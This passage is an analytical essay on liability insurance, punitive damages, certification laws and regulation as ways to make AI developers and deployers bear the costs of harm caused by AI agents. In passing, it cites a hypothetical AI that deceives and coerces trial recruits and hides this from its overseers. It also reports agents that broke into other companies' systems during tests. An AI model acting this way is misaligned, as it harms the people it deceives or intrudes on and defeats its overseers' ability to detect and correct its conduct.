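Many safeguards also address only one of the two risks. A limit on refunds prevents routine losses, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model to design a pathogen. Protecting a model from theft by a foreign government might prevent a catastrophe without preventing any ordinary claims. Logs and permissions probably help most with both risks when the agent itself has access to something dangerous, such as a power grid, and least when the danger comes from what outsiders do with the model.

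An insurer could even reward the wrong improvement. Suppose the developer trains its agents to avoid visible mistakes, which cuts the chance of the $20 million loss from 10% to 2% but leaves the catastrophe just as likely. Expected claims fall by 80%, and the premium should fall too, but expected harm falls by less than 2%. The developer also gets fewer warnings that something is wrong. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risk after smaller accidents, accepts that liability could have this effect. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he says any extra damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one.

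### Trout's two mandates

Trout's 2025 article compares two laws that would make AI companies buy liability insurance.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the named risks |
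| Who may insure | Any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no captive that covers only its owner |

Trout expects the shallow mandate to achieve little. Several insurers would compete for the business, keep prices down to win customers and collect data, and wait for claims before working out what the risk costs. They would exclude biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure if the law allowed it. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives. The mandate would at least make coverage clearer, because insurers would probably remove AI risks from their ordinary policies and sell separate coverage for them.

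Trout doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million of cover, which would be too little for the deep mandate. He doesn't want AI development to stop for lack of insurance, so he suggests that governments encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, where they would share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. This would cost the developers more than a mutual, so the threat of it should help them agree to form one. Either body would probably have no competitors and would only price and reduce the risks named in the law. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members.

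The main weakness is the low limit. With $2 billion of cover, the insurer in the example still bears only about 4% of the expected harm. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save it $1 million a year, so it wouldn't ask for the $5 million test. Trout argues that above a certain level, a larger potential loss doesn't lead to more precautions. An insurer that would be ruined by a $2 billion claim may well take as much care as one facing a $100 billion claim. But that argument depends on the insurer's fear of bankruptcy, since the expected savings are too small to justify much work.

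The premium might give the developer a stronger incentive. At 6% of the limit, the lowest rate Trout mentions for much smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year, although the expected claims in the example are only $4 million. A developer could save a lot of money by convincing the insurer that its models were safe, provided that the insurer can judge the evidence and that a monopoly insurer would pass on the savings. A mutual is more likely to pass them on because it returns its surplus to its members.

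Compulsory insurance could also lead insurers to lobby against stricter liability law, because they would pay the extra claims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that courts tend to award more against insured defendants. He also cites a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby influenced them. Those reforms affected many industries, so the study may be weak evidence about a law that concerns a handful of AI companies and one insurer.

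### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) illustrates his proposal with an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its overseers. The drug causes 100 patients $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so the court divides this amount among the patients, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

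The same method could correct the 2% problem. The developer in the example has a $20 million accident once in ten years on average, while the catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million a year. If courts added an average of $1 billion to the damages for each accident, the developer's expected liability would rise to $102 million a year. Adding only $100 million would cover a tenth of the catastrophe's expected cost, because an accident gives courts a chance to award damages only once in ten years on average. Weil's drug trial doesn't adjust for how often the smaller accident happens. To do so, a court would have to estimate the chance of that accident as well as the chance of the catastrophe.

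US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove against an AI developer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't remove a constitutional limit.

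Smaller awards would still change the incentives. If courts awarded an extra nine times the compensation for every $20 million accident, the developer would owe $200 million per accident, or an average of $20 million a year. It would then pay for about 20% of the expected harm instead of 2%.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that accidents linked to catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that courts would improvise their estimates of that risk and disagree widely. He thinks developers might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather rely on a regulator, but a regulator can revise one estimate for the whole industry, while juries may reach very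 different ones.

Weil acknowledges a more basic limit of liability. Developers and their insurers can ignore the risk of a catastrophe that is likely to come without smaller accidents first, because any lawsuit would come too late.

Weil also wants compulsory liability insurance, with the required amount rising as models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it could afford the insurance or had enough spare capital to cover the risk itself. Trout would not accept the developer's own capital, because he thinks an overconfident company needs someone else to judge its risks. Weil's position is more defensible if punitive damages work as he intends, since a rich developer would then face the full cost.

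Insurers would have a larger stake only if their policies covered the punitive damages, and many US states restrict such cover. Where state law forbids it, the developer's expected bill rises but the insurer's stake stays at the original $2 million.

#### A government fee instead

Trout's 2024 paper proposes that each company training a model above a certain size pay the government a fee for catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong. The fee would depend on what disasters would cost and how likely experts think they are. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for a disaster. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion loss at 0.1%, the fee would be $100 million, the full expected cost of the risk that the private insurer excludes.

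The experts would include the developers, who know the most and have the strongest reason to understate the danger. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 40% of the experts put the chance above one in 1,000, but predicted on average that only 20% would, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so an honest answer usually has the best chance of being more common than predicted. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

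The fees would help to pay for safety research through a formula that favours projects with many backers:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. This would give competitors a reason to fund research that benefits all of them.

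Rewarding experts for honest answers in the survey can't give them knowledge that nobody has. If most of them share the same mistake, the fee will be wrong too. Trout accepts that both methods need more testing.

### Certification that limits liability

Another group of proposals would reward developers and deployers for passing an independent inspection by making them harder to sue. CSIS recommends that governments license private verification organisations to do the inspecting, and describes several such schemes. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the report.)

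Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows the state to license up to five of these organisations from July 2027. Companies may choose whether to take part, and courts must give a certificate some weight as evidence. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in early August, would go further by requiring courts to presume that a certified company was not liable for harm in the category the inspectors had checked. The victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or proof that the company had misled the inspectors or hidden a serious risk found later.

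On September 9, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a certification bill, and a second bill that creates a register of AI auditors. While SB 813 was before the legislature, CSIS described it as offering protection from liability. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) says that SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations, but the article does not mention liability protection. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned of conflicting standards.

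Certification could help insurers by providing information about a company that they struggle to get themselves. Protecting certified companies from lawsuits works against this benefit. If certification meant that victims of the $20 million loss lost half of their cases, the insurer's expected claims would fall from $2 million to $1 million, and it would have half as much reason to check anything itself. The company would have a good reason to pass the inspection but less reason to exceed the standard. Weil similarly argues that regulation and negligence law reward familiar precautions more than the search for new ones. That is a serious drawback when nobody knows which precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

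Weil also fears that developers will choose and pay the least demanding inspectors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that the state would license inspectors, and that the Connecticut and Ohio schemes forbid them to work for a company they inspect or own shares in it. It adds that an insurer relying on a certificate still risks its own money. These rules should prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but an inspector can still lose a client by being strict, and the insurer risks its money only on the losses it covers.

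Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, a developer that published its safety plan and a transparency report would be liable for critical harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A liability insurer would then have almost no reason to worry about a developer that was merely careless.

### Who is liable, and for what

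Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise the group's draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. They argue that insurance probably won't do this unless the companies are liable for those costs.

Deployers may be least likely to be liable for the most alarming failures. Weil and colleagues consider what would happen if courts treated an agent like an employee. If the agent pursued the deployer's goal by a method the deployer would reject, the deployer would probably have to pay. If the agent started pursuing goals of its own, the deployer's liability would probably end, much as an employer doesn't pay for harm that an employee does on a private errand. The deployer's insurer would then cover the harm in the first case but not the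 second. Victims could still try to prove that the deployer had been negligent. No court has yet held an AI system responsible for a wrong, so this is a prediction about how the law might develop.

The developer is easier to hold responsible if the law names it directly. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, summarizes model legislation that would make leading developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. Such harm includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Deployers would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

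Such a law would suit Trout's deep mandate, because one insurer could add up everything it might owe. Without a duty to buy insurance, which the summary doesn't mention, the law would do less, because a developer that couldn't pay for the harm would still have too little reason to prevent it. The exemption would also remove any reason deployers' insurers had to prevent a catastrophe. That might be acceptable, since most deployers can do little about the model's design.

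Weil's proposal depends on a successful claim over the small accident. If a contract or a certificate defeats that claim, the court can't add punitive damages for the larger risk, however clear the warning was.

### When insurers refuse

A refusal to insure can stop an activity. CSIS cites the 2012 sanctions on Iran, when the US and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major ports require that insurance, so the ships had almost nowhere to unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS concludes that for many American businesses, an activity that no one will insure is effectively forbidden.

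That conclusion is too strong for AI agents. The tankers stopped because the ports checked their insurance, but no similar authority checks whether a firm has AI cover before it switches on an agent.

Without such a check, an insurer's refusal may stop the wrong firms from using agents. Suppose an agent earns a firm $50,000 a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. Even without insurance, the firm comes out $40,000 ahead on average. A cautious firm with enough assets to pay for the loss may still give up the agent, because it could lose the whole $1 million. The software company from earlier sections can lose only its $200,000 in assets, so its expected loss is just $2,000. It will probably keep using its agent, even though it couldn't pay its victims in full.

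An insurer's refusal to cover a risk can warn buyers, but only if they notice it. A firm may renew its policy without reading a new exclusion, or learn what an older policy covers only after somebody sues. In February 2026, according to CSIS, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Meta can pay its own lawyers, but a small deployer might go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing. CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. More buyers would then learn of a refusal before a loss.

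Contracts can make insurance compulsory without a new law, because business customers often refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they are insured. A bank that lets a supplier's AI agent move money could insist on cover for that risk, and the supplier would lose the contract if it couldn't get the cover. The bank would need to ask about AI specifically, because a certificate of general liability insurance may not mention an AI exclusion. This can protect the bank, but strangers whom the agent might harm have no contract through which to require insurance.

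Insurers may not keep refusing cover. CSIS reports that legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already cover some AI claims and a specialist market is growing. If they are right about routine losses, most deployers will soon be able to buy cover, and refusals will do little to restrain them.

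### The law at the end of 2026

No US or EU law appears to require AI developers or deployers in general to carry insurance for harm caused by their agents. Older insurance requirements still apply to particular activities, such as driving.

The US government has instead favoured liability without compulsory insurance. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents establish whether the developer or the deployer should pay, or how careful either has to be, so insurers can't easily price the risk.

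In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties take AI developers to court (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). She and Representative Jay Obernolte have also introduced a bill requiring independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a government power to block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts (Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The power to block releases would apply to developers whether or not they wanted insurance.

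California's main law on large AI developers, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it caps the financial penalty at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They still prefer it to a law based on liability, because regulators and insurers could learn from the disclosures which safeguards work.

The European Union planned to combine safety rules with easier compensation for victims, but it dropped much of the compensation plan. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in July 2025. A revised product liability directive, passed in 2024, treats software and AI as products, but CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks it keeps the limitations that made the original largely ineffective. Many other claims will depend on each member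 state's law, so an insurer that sells across Europe will have to price the same agent differently by country.

The EU's safety rules give its regulator powers that no insurer has. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests.

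An insurer could ask the same companies for the same records, but the companies could refuse and go without cover, whereas the Commission doesn't need their agreement. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be €600 million, far more than it would lose by giving up a $50 million insurance policy. The Commission also has no policy limit, so it has as much reason to investigate the $100 billion risk as the $20 million one. But a fine doesn't compensate the victims, and the Commission is only now preparing to investigate incidents that the companies disclosed in the summer. An insurer could have made new safeguards a condition of the next renewal.

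### Does insurance crowd out regulation?

If lawmakers believe that insurers are already overseeing AI, they may not build the expertise to do it themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened with cybersecurity. They argue that 20 years ago the US could have required companies to report cyber incidents if regulators hadn't assumed that the private sector, led by insurers, would collect the data. The insurers didn't collect enough of it, and the public knew less about which defences worked.

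The delay is real, but its cause is harder to establish. According to CSIS, Congress debated cybersecurity laws from the mid-1990s onwards but passed only narrow ones for most of that time. Insurers may have filled a gap that politics had created. CSIS calls insurers the only regulator that kept up with the technology, which is hard to reconcile with Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence that premiums gave companies little reason to improve their security.

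Trout calls crowding out a very warranted concern, but argues that private and public regulation can also support each other. An industry may police itself better when it expects the government to step in if it fails. Insurers can also test a standard before the government makes it compulsory, as happened with airbags. His 2024 proposal for a government fee includes an expiry date, so lawmakers would have to decide whether it was still needed.

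Whether insurance crowds out regulation probably depends on what lawmakers give up in exchange for it. Requiring insurance on top of existing rules takes nothing away from regulators. Protecting certified companies from lawsuits is riskier, because it weakens both the courts and the insurers and leaves the public relying on the inspectors.

Insurers and governments can work together most easily on incident reporting. Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, and so do Schwarcz and Wolff, who otherwise expect much less from insurers. CSIS notes that a law signed in Illinois in July 2026 gives leading developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An insurer can require reports only from its own policyholders, and it has little reason to ask about risks its policies exclude.
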